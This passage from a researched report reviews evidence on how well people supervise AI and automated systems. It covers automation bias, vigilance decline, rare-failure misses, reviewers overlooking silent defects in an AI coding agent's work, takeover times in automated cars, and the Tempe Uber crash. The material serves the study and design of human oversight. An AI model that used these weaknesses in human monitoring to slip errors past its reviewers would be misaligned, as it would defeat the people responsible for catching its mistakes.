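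Most of those AI systems were simple classifiers. The same researchers repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), with 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again beat people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, the combination fell short of the better of the two alone by 0.35, or by 0.20 without the most unusual experiments. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, but the experiments differed in many other ways, so the division of labour may not be the reason.

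AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the data for this update, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. A second AI model, from a different developer, checked the figures from another 30 papers and found no errors. That is only modest reassurance, because two models can miss the same mistakes. A better reason to believe the result is that it agrees with the earlier analysis, which covered almost entirely different studies.

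Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, studied how people use a machine's advice. They asked 1,156 people recruited online to predict whether defendants released before trial would be rearrested or miss a court date, and 732 to predict whether borrowers would default. Each participant judged 40 real cases and earned more for accurate predictions. A statistical model made predictions for the same cases. Each prediction's score was 1 minus the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so a perfect score is 1.

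| Average score | Defendants | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| People shown the model's prediction | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| People who predicted first, then saw the model's prediction and could revise | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| The model alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

Green and Chen tested five ways of giving people the model's advice, each with two kinds of prediction. People scored below the model with all five. When the model was more accurate, people relied on it more in only one of the ten combinations and less in three. Their confidence didn't indicate how accurate they were either. Telling them the outcome after each case made their predictions less accurate, because many began predicting 0% or 100%. The participants were laypeople, so judges and loan officers may do better.

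### Trials with doctors

*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three recent randomised trials of physicians using language models. In a 2024 trial, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well on its own. In a 2025 trial on managing patients' care, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer, and did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone. In a 2026 trial, physicians' diagnoses improved whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second, but the combination was again not clearly better than the AI alone. The last two trials don't rule out a small advantage for either the combination or the AI alone. The first two used GPT-4, which dates from 2023, so they are better evidence about physicians than about today's models.

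Another experiment, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), measured both useful trust, where physicians accept a language model's correct advice, and harmful trust, where they accept its wrong advice. The 46 physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly without the model's help and 82.6% with it. When a physician's own answer was wrong and the model's was right, the physician switched 64% of the time. This rate was 77% when the model's advice came with a supporting citation and 34% when it didn't. But physicians resisted only 35% of wrong advice that came with a citation, compared with 92% of wrong advice without one.

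With a citation, physicians therefore rejected less of the model's correct advice (a lower f) and caught fewer of its errors (a lower h). At these rates, the trade-off is worthwhile if the model is right in more than about 57% of its disagreements with the physician. A strong model probably is, in which case the physician's answers improve but she becomes less useful as a check.

### What a weaker reviewer can still add

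A person who makes more errors than a machine can still help if she makes different ones. Suppose that, of 10,000 payments, the agent gets 1% wrong and the clerk, working alone, would misjudge 10%, and that their errors are unrelated. She would catch 90 of the agent's 100 errors, but she would also object to 990 of its 9,900 correct payments. In their 1,080 disagreements, the agent would be right 11 times out of 12.

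Suppose an agent handles 10,000 payments and gets 100 wrong. A clerk reviews them all and disagrees with the agent on 1,080, including 90 of the errors. If she overrules the agent each time they disagree, she makes the results far worse, because the agent was right in the other 990 cases. If she instead looks for further evidence when they disagree, she can find 90 of the 100 errors by investigating only 1,080 payments. Those 1,080 would contain fewer of the agent's errors if she tended to make the same mistakes as the agent. For example, a clerk who learned the tax rules from the agent's explanations may agree with it in the cases where it is wrong.

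*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested whether experts can use such differences. In the study, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays with an AI system's estimate of the probability of disease, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The AI was an image classifier from 2019 that saw only the X-ray, and it was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. A formula that combined a radiologist's own estimate with the AI's would have been more accurate than the AI alone, and more accurate than 86% of the radiologists.

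When the radiologists saw the AI's estimate, they moved towards it, but on average their accuracy did not improve. The estimate helped when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and did harm when the AI was unsure. Agarwal and colleagues found that this behaviour was best fitted by a model in which radiologists make two mistakes. They gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight it deserved, while giving their own nearly full weight. They also treated the two opinions as independent, although both came partly from the same X-ray. A faint shadow that worries the radiologist may also have raised the AI's estimate, and counting it twice makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

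The researchers then worked out who should decide each case, given the AI's estimate and a cost of about $10 for a radiologist's reading. For one condition, cloudy areas in the lungs, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If a miss costs enough, people should take part in about half of the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's estimate. The AI is unsure about these cases, so e is high, and the cost of a miss determines how many of them justify a person's time. The same approach would give the clerk the payments that the agent is least sure about and ask for her judgement before showing her the agent's. This works only if the agent is less sure when it is more likely to be wrong, which the company would have to check.

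A reviewer may also be worth involving because she knows facts the machine lacks. In the radiology experiment, access to clinical history brought the radiologists' estimates slightly closer, by 4%, to the verdict of a panel of five specialists, while the AI's estimate produced no reliable gain. This advantage may be temporary, because a hospital or a company can connect its records to a newer system. The clerk's advantage is more durable, because her phone call creates new evidence. Before relying on a reviewer's knowledge, a company should ask whether it could give the agent the same information.

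A reviewer may also contribute value judgments. An agent might correctly apply a contract by withholding money from a small supplier that the company would rather keep in business. Whether that is an error depends on what the company wants, so it can't be determined from a measured error rate. But personal discretion can also make decisions worse. In Green and Chen's experiment, participants saw each defendant's race, which the model did not use. When the model predicted a higher risk than unaided people did, its influence on participants' predictions was about four times as large for black defendants as for white defendants. Asking participants to make their own prediction before seeing the model's removed most of the gap. A company that lets a clerk make exceptions for small suppliers should check who benefits from them.

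### Whether laboratory tasks hide the reviewer's value

People who favour human review can object that most of these experiments leave out what a reviewer knows and cares about. In Green and Chen's loan task, participants saw only the seven facts the model used, so they could improve on it only by reasoning better from them. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that the tasks researchers choose may not represent how people use AI outside the laboratory. Their analysis also leaves out work that neither people nor AI can do alone.

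The radiology experiment answers part of this objection. Its participants were professionals, and they were about as accurate as the radiologists who had originally diagnosed the same patients, so the artificial setting had not made them careless. In half of the experimental conditions, they saw the clinical history that radiologists normally have. This history made them more accurate, as the objection predicts, but did not noticeably improve their use of the AI's estimates. A reviewer can have valuable information that the AI lacks and still combine it badly with the AI's output. The result is limited because the researchers measured accuracy against the specialists' shared opinion rather than proof of disease.

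Field data capture working conditions that laboratory studies leave out, but they seldom show whether the human or the AI was right. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI tool for finding blood clots in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the AI flagged, but by the second year they rejected 12%. The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, and patient mortality did not change.

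The fall in rejections could mean that the radiologists learned which flags to trust, or that they checked less carefully. Stable mortality is only slightly reassuring, because many things besides diagnostic errors affect whether a patient dies. Some radiologists rejected half of the AI's flags and others almost none, but override rates alone can't show which of them improved on the AI.

A company that records only how often its clerk overrides the payment agent has the same problem. To estimate h and f, it has to check afterwards which of the payments she rejected were correct, and do the same for a random sample of the ones she released.

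## How well people notice rare failures

The share of failures a reviewer catches depends on her working conditions as well as her skill. A clerk who catches 80% of the wrong payments in a short test full of errors may catch a much smaller share in an ordinary month, when 99% of the AI agent's payments are right and she hasn't noticed a problem in weeks. Psychologists distinguish several reasons for this. People detect fewer failures the longer they keep watching (the vigilance decrement), and they also miss a larger share when failures are rare. When a machine has worked well, they may check it less than its real failure rate warrants (complacency). They may also rely on the machine's advice, or on the absence of a warning, instead of looking for evidence themselves (automation bias).

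### Watching for a long time

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why radar operators missed more signals late in a watch. He built a simple substitute for the radar screen, a blank clock face with a pointer that moved one step a second and occasionally jumped two steps at once. Participants had to report the double jumps, which came 12 times in each half-hour, or about once in 150 movements.

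Mackworth reported the results in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). The 25 people who watched for two hours detected about 85% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and about 74% in the second. After that, detection declined only slightly. People who rested for half an hour after the first half-hour recovered fully, and asking watchers by telephone to try harder helped for a while.

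The decline usually happens because people demand more evidence before responding. In most later experiments, false alarms fell along with hits, while sensitivity, the ability to tell the signal from everything else, stayed about the same. But Raja Parasuraman and Roy Davies (1977) found that sensitivity itself tends to fall when events arrive quickly, at about 24 a minute or more, and the watcher has to compare each one with a standard held in memory. A clerk who scrolls through payments while trying to remember each supplier's contract faces this harder task. If the screen shows the invoice beside the order, she can compare them directly.

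Watching is also tiring, even though the watcher may seem idle. *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008), by Joel Warm, Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews, reviews evidence for this from workload ratings, stress reports and blood flow in the brain. A company therefore shouldn't treat monitoring as a rest between more demanding jobs. In clock tests in the 1960s, Jane Mackworth found that feedback raised sensitivity and slowed the decline. But the clerk gets little feedback, because she usually learns that she wrongly released a payment only if someone complains.

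### Why rarity raises misses

Rare failures are easier to miss even at the start of a shift. Suppose a reviewer has a sensitivity of d′ = 2 and looks at all 10,000 payments, of which 100 are wrong. The table shows what happens if only her criterion changes:

| Criterion c | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Wrong payments flagged | Right payments flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 16% | 84 | about 1,570 |
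| 1 | 50% | 2% | 50 | about 225 |
| 2.3 | 10% | 0.05% | 10 | about 5 |

When the criterion moves from 0 to 1, she catches 34 fewer wrong payments but raises about 1,345 fewer false alarms. Her ability to tell wrong payments from right ones stays the same.

Rarity gives her a reason to make this move. With the error rate e and the costs L (a missed wrong payment) and B (a wrongly blocked right one) from the earlier calculation, the criterion with the lowest expected cost is

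c = (1/d′) · ln[(1 − e)·B / (e·L)]

If the two mistakes cost the same, the best criterion is 0 when half of the payments are wrong, about 1 when 12% are wrong and about 2.3 when 1% are wrong. In the 1% case, a reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should let about 90 of the 100 wrong payments through. If missing a wrong payment costs 99 times as much as blocking a right one, the best criterion in that case is 0 again. Her employer should tell her what each mistake costs, because otherwise she may reasonably choose a criterion that keeps the number of mistakes low but lets expensive ones through.

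In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They also gave up searching sooner when tools were rare. This is a separate problem from requiring stronger evidence before reporting a tool, since a reviewer who stops reading an invoice after the first line never sees any evidence further down.

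Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff questioned the explanation in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007). When they let people correct their last answer, the extra misses largely disappeared, which suggested that people had pressed "no" out of habit and noticed the mistake too late. Wolfe's group replied with more complex luggage pictures, in which people still missed many rare targets even when they could correct their answers. An undo button on an approval screen can therefore help a reviewer who clicks too hastily, but not one who never saw the fault.

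Adding artificial signals that resemble real ones can reduce the vigilance decrement, the decline in people's ability to detect signals as they keep watching. This is one argument for planting faults in the material a reviewer checks.

### Relying on a machine that usually works

The people in these experiments searched without help. A supervisor usually has a machine that already does the work or checks for faults, and this changes how she divides her attention. *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested 40 people in two experiments with a PC flight simulation. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges, and they had to catch any malfunctions it missed.

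For some participants, the automation consistently caught either 14 or 9 of every 16 malfunctions. For others, it switched between these two rates every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with constant automation detected far fewer of its failures than people with variable automation. On average, they caught about 33%, compared with 82%. When monitoring was the only task, however, people caught nearly all the failures whether or not reliability varied.

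Steady performance therefore made people worse at noticing failures mostly when they had other things to do. The rarity of failures can't explain this result, because even the more reliable system failed twice in ten minutes. A clerk who answers suppliers' emails while monitoring a steady payment agent is in much the same position, although nobody would want to make the agent less steady just to keep her alert.

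Linda Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, distinguishes two kinds of error that automation can cause. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't point it out, as when the agent raises no warning about a duplicate invoice and the clerk releases it. In a commission error, a person follows the machine's wrong advice without checking it, or despite evidence against it, as when the agent labels an invoice "matches the order" and the clerk approves it although the order on her screen shows another amount.

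In the report's first experiment, 80 students steered a simulated aircraft, watched gauges and pressed a button when they passed points on a map. Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick also published this experiment in 1999 as *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* Half the students had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. Of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave wrong instructions for another six.

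| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Share noticed of the six events the aid missed | 59% | 97% |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |
| Share of the six wrong instructions followed | 65% | No instructions |

Nearly a quarter of the students with the aid followed all six wrong instructions. On average, they thought it gave correct instructions about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so they hadn't simply assumed it was perfect. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds.

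Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) presented the experiment as a warning about modern cockpit design. But overall scores were higher with the aid, because it improved performance on the other 88 events enough to outweigh the extra errors. The aid would still do more harm than good if it tended to miss the event that causes a crash.

### Experience, instructions and a second person

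Professionals make these errors too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast X-rays on a standard scale. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each image. Its first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
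|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82% | 46% |

The most experienced group was misled less often by wrong suggestions, but still got more than half of the images with wrong suggestions wrong. That group had only five people, so the size of its advantage is uncertain. The researchers also chose the wrong suggestions and included them frequently, so the percentages don't predict how many errors radiologists would miss with a real product.

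Experience doesn't always help people notice failures. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested 25 airline pilots in a simulator for *Automation Bias* (1998). The pilots missed a little over half of the events in which the automation failed, and those with more flying experience were less likely to notice. The more experienced pilots may have learned from thousands of uneventful hours that the automation seldom failed. If so, long experience with a reliable machine can offset the benefit of experience with the task.

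Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed the research and found complacency and automation bias in both novices and experts, and automation bias in teams as well. They concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. In their account, attention is central to both problems.

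Training can reduce some errors even if it cannot prevent them. In her second experiment, Skitka tested 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. Some were told that they could verify the aid's instructions, some that they must, and some also learned about omission and commission errors. With the usual training, participants followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong instructions. Telling them that they must verify brought no reliable improvement, and neither did displaying "Verify" beside every instruction. Explaining the two kinds of error cut the average by about a third, to 2.59, but didn't reduce omission errors.

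Working in pairs didn't reduce either kind of error. The second person had to solve arithmetic problems as well as watch the display, which may have weakened the check. But co-pilots and second signatories also have other work. A company shouldn't assume that two clerks who look at the same screen and the same green tick will judge independently.

Letting people experience an aid's failures during training may do more than a warning. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), J. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey had 24 people manage a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had experienced some of the aid's failures during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly. They still didn't check everything they needed to, which supports the review's caution about prevention, but the result suggests that training can improve checking.

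### Silent defects in an AI agent's code

The older experiments mostly used gauges, pictures and simple advice. In *Looks Fine to Me*, the coding-agent experiment mentioned earlier, 36 participants, mostly intermediate Python programmers, each completed six short tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent initially produced one correct solution, one with a silent defect that passed the supplied tests, and one with a visible defect that failed the tests and had a comment explaining the problem. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

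Participants readily recognised the visible defects, and they had to make the code pass before moving on. They resolved only 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was similar whether or not they had resolved the defect.

The researchers followed each silent defect through the stages of checking:

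| What the participant did | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it after this kind of check | 26 |

Participants resolved two more defects in other ways. The most common failure was to check something, but nothing relevant to the defect. In a billing task, for example, the agent ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Running the supplied example again, or asking the agent to check its own code, might not reveal this. A test with a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. In five cases, a participant produced evidence that revealed the defect but didn't recognise the defect, and in four others the participant recognised it but didn't fix it. Some drivers of automated cars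 have likewise watched a hazard approach without acting.

More skilled programmers resolved more of their silent defects. The six beginners resolved 17%, the 23 intermediate programmers 39% and the seven advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, although some of the extra time presumably went into repairing it.

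People's ratings of their own thoroughness were a better sign of success than their confidence. Sixteen participants resolved one silent defect but not the other, and on average they rated their thoroughness almost one point higher out of five on the task they got right. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably predict who would succeed, so an employer who monitors where reviewers look would learn little about whether they find defects.

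After the first round, participants saw how their three solutions had performed. Their success with silent defects then rose from 28% to 51%. They made extra checks about as often as before, but more of those checks targeted the right risk, and participants interpreted the results better. Their average confidence barely changed. Practice may explain part of the improvement in success.

#### The short-lived effect of a visible failure

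A visible failure seemed to make participants more careful, but only briefly. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible one, but 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. Seeing the agent fail gives people a reason to check its next piece of work closely, and a single success may be enough to remove that reason.

The counts are too small to establish how quickly the effect fades. Even if the tasks were independent, the 1 in 11 would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from almost zero to about 40%, and the 12 in 24 would be compatible with a rate from about 30% to 70%. The tasks weren't independent, because six people did the 11 tasks and twelve did the 24. If those six people had resolved one more defect, an ordinary comparison of the two counts would no longer have been statistically significant.

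Differences between tasks add to the uncertainty. Participants resolved 75% of the silent defects in the billing task but only 8% in a task about class timetables. The difference between the two sequences remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. But across all silent defects, the success rate was 39% before a visible failure and 40% after one. The researchers describe the short-lived effect as suggestive. A supervisor can reasonably check more carefully after a failure, but these numbers are too uncertain to determine how long to keep doing so.

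The overall detection rate is better supported than this sequence effect, though it still depends on the six defects chosen. Two of every three initial solutions were wrong, so rarity can't explain why participants missed the silent defects. In normal work with a more reliable agent, a reviewer could find it just as hard to choose a useful check and have less reason to look for one.

### When checking less is sensible

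A supervisor can miss a failure without being complacent, as Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in *Attention and Complacency* (2000). She has several things to watch and can't watch them all continuously. Her best strategy is to look most often where she is likely to find something important, and only occasionally at a machine that rarely fails. If the machine fails between two looks, she will miss the failure even though she followed the best strategy. To show that she was complacent, a researcher has to work out how often she should have looked and show that she looked less often than that.

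Suppose the payment agent's supervisor takes three minutes to check a payment. At €30 an hour, each check costs €1.50. Suppose also that an average wrong payment costs €50 and that she catches 80% of the wrong payments she checks. If 1% of ordinary payments are wrong, checking one saves an average of 0.01 × 0.8 × €50, or €0.40, so she should not check them. Among payments held by the 2% rule, 10% are wrong, so a check saves an average of €4 and is worth making. Ignoring the cost of false alarms, checking saves more than it costs only when the error rate is above 3.75%. She is therefore not complacent if she skips the ordinary payments, even though she will miss most of their errors, but she is complacent if she approves held payments without checking them, even in a month when all of them happen to be right.

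This objection weakens any study that infers complacency from misses alone, but it is less convincing as a full explanation of the 1993 flight simulation. Some of the participants with constant automation supervised a system that missed 7 of every 16 malfunctions, so they had little reason to look away. Participants with variable automation had the same other tasks and still caught most of the automation's failures.

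Bahner and colleagues addressed the objection more directly by measuring what people looked at. For each fault in their simulated plant, they could specify which readings a person needed to verify the aid's diagnosis. Participants looked at fewer readings than they needed, and those who accepted a wrong diagnosis tended to have checked the fewest. But Moray and Inagaki could still reply that checking every necessary reading isn't always the best strategy, because looking takes time and the aid is usually right. Settling the matter would also require knowing the aid's error rate and how serious each mistake would be, as in the payment example.

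The interviews that preceded the coding experiment support both sides. Several of the 12 regular AI users said that they deliberately checked less when little was at stake or they were short of time. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Others realised only afterwards that they hadn't been paying attention. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants who missed a defect were mostly highly confident that the code was right. This is also hard to explain as a risk they knowingly took, because someone who knowingly skips a check should be less sure of the result.

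### Whether laboratory monitoring resembles real work

Moray and Inagaki question the standard for judging people who monitor systems, while other critics doubt that the experiments are realistic. Robert Mackie argued in the 1980s that vigilance experiments had limited relevance to operational work. In *In Search of Vigilance* (2013), Peter Hancock went further and argued that the decline in detection over time is largely a product of the task. Experimenters give people a dull display they didn't choose, remove anything else of interest and measure how their attention fails. People can watch things they care about for much longer.

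Real operators also have advantages that laboratory participants often lack. They can talk to colleagues, move around and use other signs of trouble, and a serious failure matters to them. But the laboratory task may be easier in other ways, because participants know that signals will come. In Mackworth's test they came 12 times in half an hour, while a real operator may wait months for one. Laboratory tests could therefore make people seem either worse or better at noticing failures than they are at work.

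Researchers have also found the decrement in simulations that look more like real jobs, including detecting computer intrusions, driving semi-automated trains and controlling industrial processes. These findings weaken the objection about simple clock faces more than the objection about motivation, because the tasks are still simulated. Hancock's argument also doesn't solve the problem for an employer who asks someone to watch a dull display that she didn't choose, because if the design of the job causes the decline, the employer has to redesign the job.

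The best evidence from ordinary work is about how rarity affects detection. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 breast X-rays with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a special session, where half the cases showed cancer, they missed 12%. Inexperience and indifference are not convincing explanations for the misses in normal screening, because the radiologists were experts with patients to protect. However, the six knew the special session was a test, which may explain part of the difference.

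Among people who supervise AI agents, the vigilance decrement matters most to someone watching a live display. It matters less to a developer who does something else while an agent works and then reviews the result at her own pace. Misplaced reliance and the rarity of failures affect both. If the payment company tests its clerk on a batch in which half the payments are wrong, it will probably overestimate the share of errors she catches in a normal month.

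## Stopping a system or taking over from it in time

To prevent harm, a supervisor has to notice a failure, work out what is happening, decide what to do and act, and her action needs time to take effect. Together these steps must take less time than the failure takes to do harm:

t(notice) + t(understand) + t(decide) + t(act) < t(harm)

The right-hand side is the time she has. A design can help her by shortening the steps on the left or by giving her more time, which is often easier.

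### The time budget of a car and of a payment agent

A car at 100 km/h covers 139 metres in five seconds. Suppose that a lorry is standing that far ahead and the car's automation fails to brake. At a firm deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, the car needs 55 metres to stop, so the driver can use up the other 84 metres before she brakes. The longest takeover time that still avoids a collision is

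D/v − v/(2a)

where D is the distance to the lorry, v the speed and a the deceleration. Here it is 5.0 − 2.0 = 3.0 seconds. A driver who brakes after 2.7 seconds stops about 9 metres short of the lorry. One who brakes after 3.6 seconds hits it at about 54 km/h. At 130 km/h, with the lorry at the same distance, she would have only 1.3 seconds.

The payment agent is faster than the car. If the bank sends money as soon as the agent asks, a forged change of bank details does its harm within seconds, and the phone call that would expose it takes ten minutes, so no clerk can stop the payment in time. Holding each payment for a day gives the clerk time to check it. If the agent prepares a payment at four on Monday afternoon, the clerk can see it at nine on Tuesday, reach the supplier by eleven and cancel with five hours to spare. The same payment prepared on a Friday would leave on Saturday afternoon,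 before the clerk is back, so the company should count the hold in working days. The hold needn't make suppliers wait longer, because most invoices are due weeks after they arrive and the agent can prepare each payment a day earlier.

Organisations can also reduce the time people have to intervene without changing anyone's formal authority. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column in The Straits Times, describes this in warfare. When the steps from finding a target to attacking it take minutes or seconds instead of hours, the person with the final decision may no longer have time to make it.

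### How long takeovers take

Research on automated cars gives the best figures for fast takeovers. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. They measured the time from a warning or a visible hazard until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds, and the averages for single experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Comparisons within the same study showed what made drivers faster or slower:

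| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Hands-free visual task instead of no task | +0.29 s |
| A request to take over instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Request by sound instead of by a visual signal alone | −1.41 s |

The last figure comes from five studies at most. The first figure shows that takeover time isn't a fixed human limit, since people take longer when they have more time. In one study, drivers who saw a 60-second countdown took nearly 20 seconds on average to take over. Drivers do better on a second takeover, but a real emergency may be their first, so relying on these averages is risky.

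The time allowed for taking over should also suit slow drivers, not just the average one. Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that individual drivers can take much longer than the mean, and that collisions happen among the slowest. Suppose that drivers take 2.7 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of one second, and that their times follow a lognormal curve, which has a long tail of slow responses. About three in ten would then miss the 3.0-second limit in the lorry example. For 99 in 100 to react in time, drivers would need 7.8 seconds, made up of 5.8 seconds to react and the 2.0 seconds that the formula subtracts for braking. Earlier reviews cited by Zhang and colleagues used other methods and reached similar figures. According to one, less than seven seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver, and according to another, ten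 seconds is adequate.

Nearly all the studies used driving simulators, and they measured the time to the driver's first intervention, whether or not it was a good one. Extra time also seems to improve the quality of the intervention. Liang's (2025) review of the field, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, links longer time budgets to slower but better takeovers.

### Out of the loop

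When a person takes over from a machine, moving a foot to the brake takes little time, but working out a situation the machine had been handling can cause much of the delay. Human factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied it using a navigation task automated by an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules. When the system failed, people took longer to decide if they had low situation awareness, which means perceiving what is going on, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. The researchers thought people most likely lost awareness because they had gone from actively processing information to passively receiving it. How much control people kept while the system was working affected how much awareness they lost.

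Linda Onnasch and colleagues (2014) pooled 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation, to test whether the pattern holds more widely. They used a rank correlation, which is +1 if a measure always rises with the degree of automation and −1 if it always falls.

| Measure | Experiments | Average rank correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
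| Performance when the person has to take over after a failure | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people report | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation improved routine performance but made failures harder to handle. The contrast was much sharper in six experiments in which the automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. In those, the degree of automation had a correlation of +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after a failure. Six experiments are too few to fix these numbers precisely, but their direction suggests that the payment company has to choose whether its agent should recommend actions or only flag changes. If the agent only points out that a bank account has changed, the clerk still has to decide what to do, and she stays familiar with the open cases. If it also recommends "release", she may be less ready to take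 over when it fails. That loss of readiness can appear within a single session, whereas manual skill fades over months.

Onnasch and colleagues found no degree of automation that had the benefit without the drawback. They recommended keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions when a return to manual work is a serious concern.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex workplaces. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so designers should draw principles from studying real settings. The pooled experiments are open to this objection because all but four used students as participants. Three studies used experts in realistic simulations, and the pattern didn't noticeably change with participants' experience, though so few studies could easily miss a difference. The trade-off is a good reason to rehearse failures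 in a particular workplace, but an employer can't use it to predict how badly her own staff would do.

### Seeing the hazard and still hitting it

Making drivers watch the road and hold the wheel does not ensure that they will take over from an automated car in time. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Trent Victor and colleagues tested 106 drivers on a test track in cars whose automation was highly reliable but not perfect. The researchers explicitly told drivers about the system's limits and their own responsibility, and reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. Of 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the object while looking at it.

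These drivers had completed the first step of the time budget but failed at a later one. According to the researchers, the drivers expected the car to deal with the object and didn't understand that they had to act. Hitting a bag is weaker evidence than hitting a car, because a driver might sensibly choose to run over a bag. But the result shows that when an eye-tracking camera confirms that a supervisor is looking, she may still not be ready to intervene.

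A more recent simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, found a similar pattern. It compared ordinary driving with Level 2 automation, in which the car steers and controls its speed while the driver must keep watching the road. The automation had no consistent effect on how soon drivers first looked at a hazard. But when a hazard developed, drivers using the automation made their first relevant manoeuvre later and had less time left to avoid a collision. Most manual drivers had acted before they were forced to.

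It is less clear how far Level 2 automation also draws drivers' eyes away from the road. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that earlier studies conflict on this and on whether the automation changes mental workload. The simulator result doesn't depend on resolving that conflict, because the drivers acted later even when they had looked in time.

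### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software did all the driving, and a single operator had to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated, and NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the sequence:

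| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6.0 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and discards her earlier positions at each switch |
| 1.2 | The software predicts a collision and suppresses braking for one second |
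| 1.0 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds, and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer |
| 0 | The car hits the pedestrian at 63 km/h |

The operator was streaming a television show and had spent about a third of the driving time looking down. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, with the pedestrian 74 metres ahead. A driver would have had to apply the brakes fully within 1.9 seconds to stop before reaching her.

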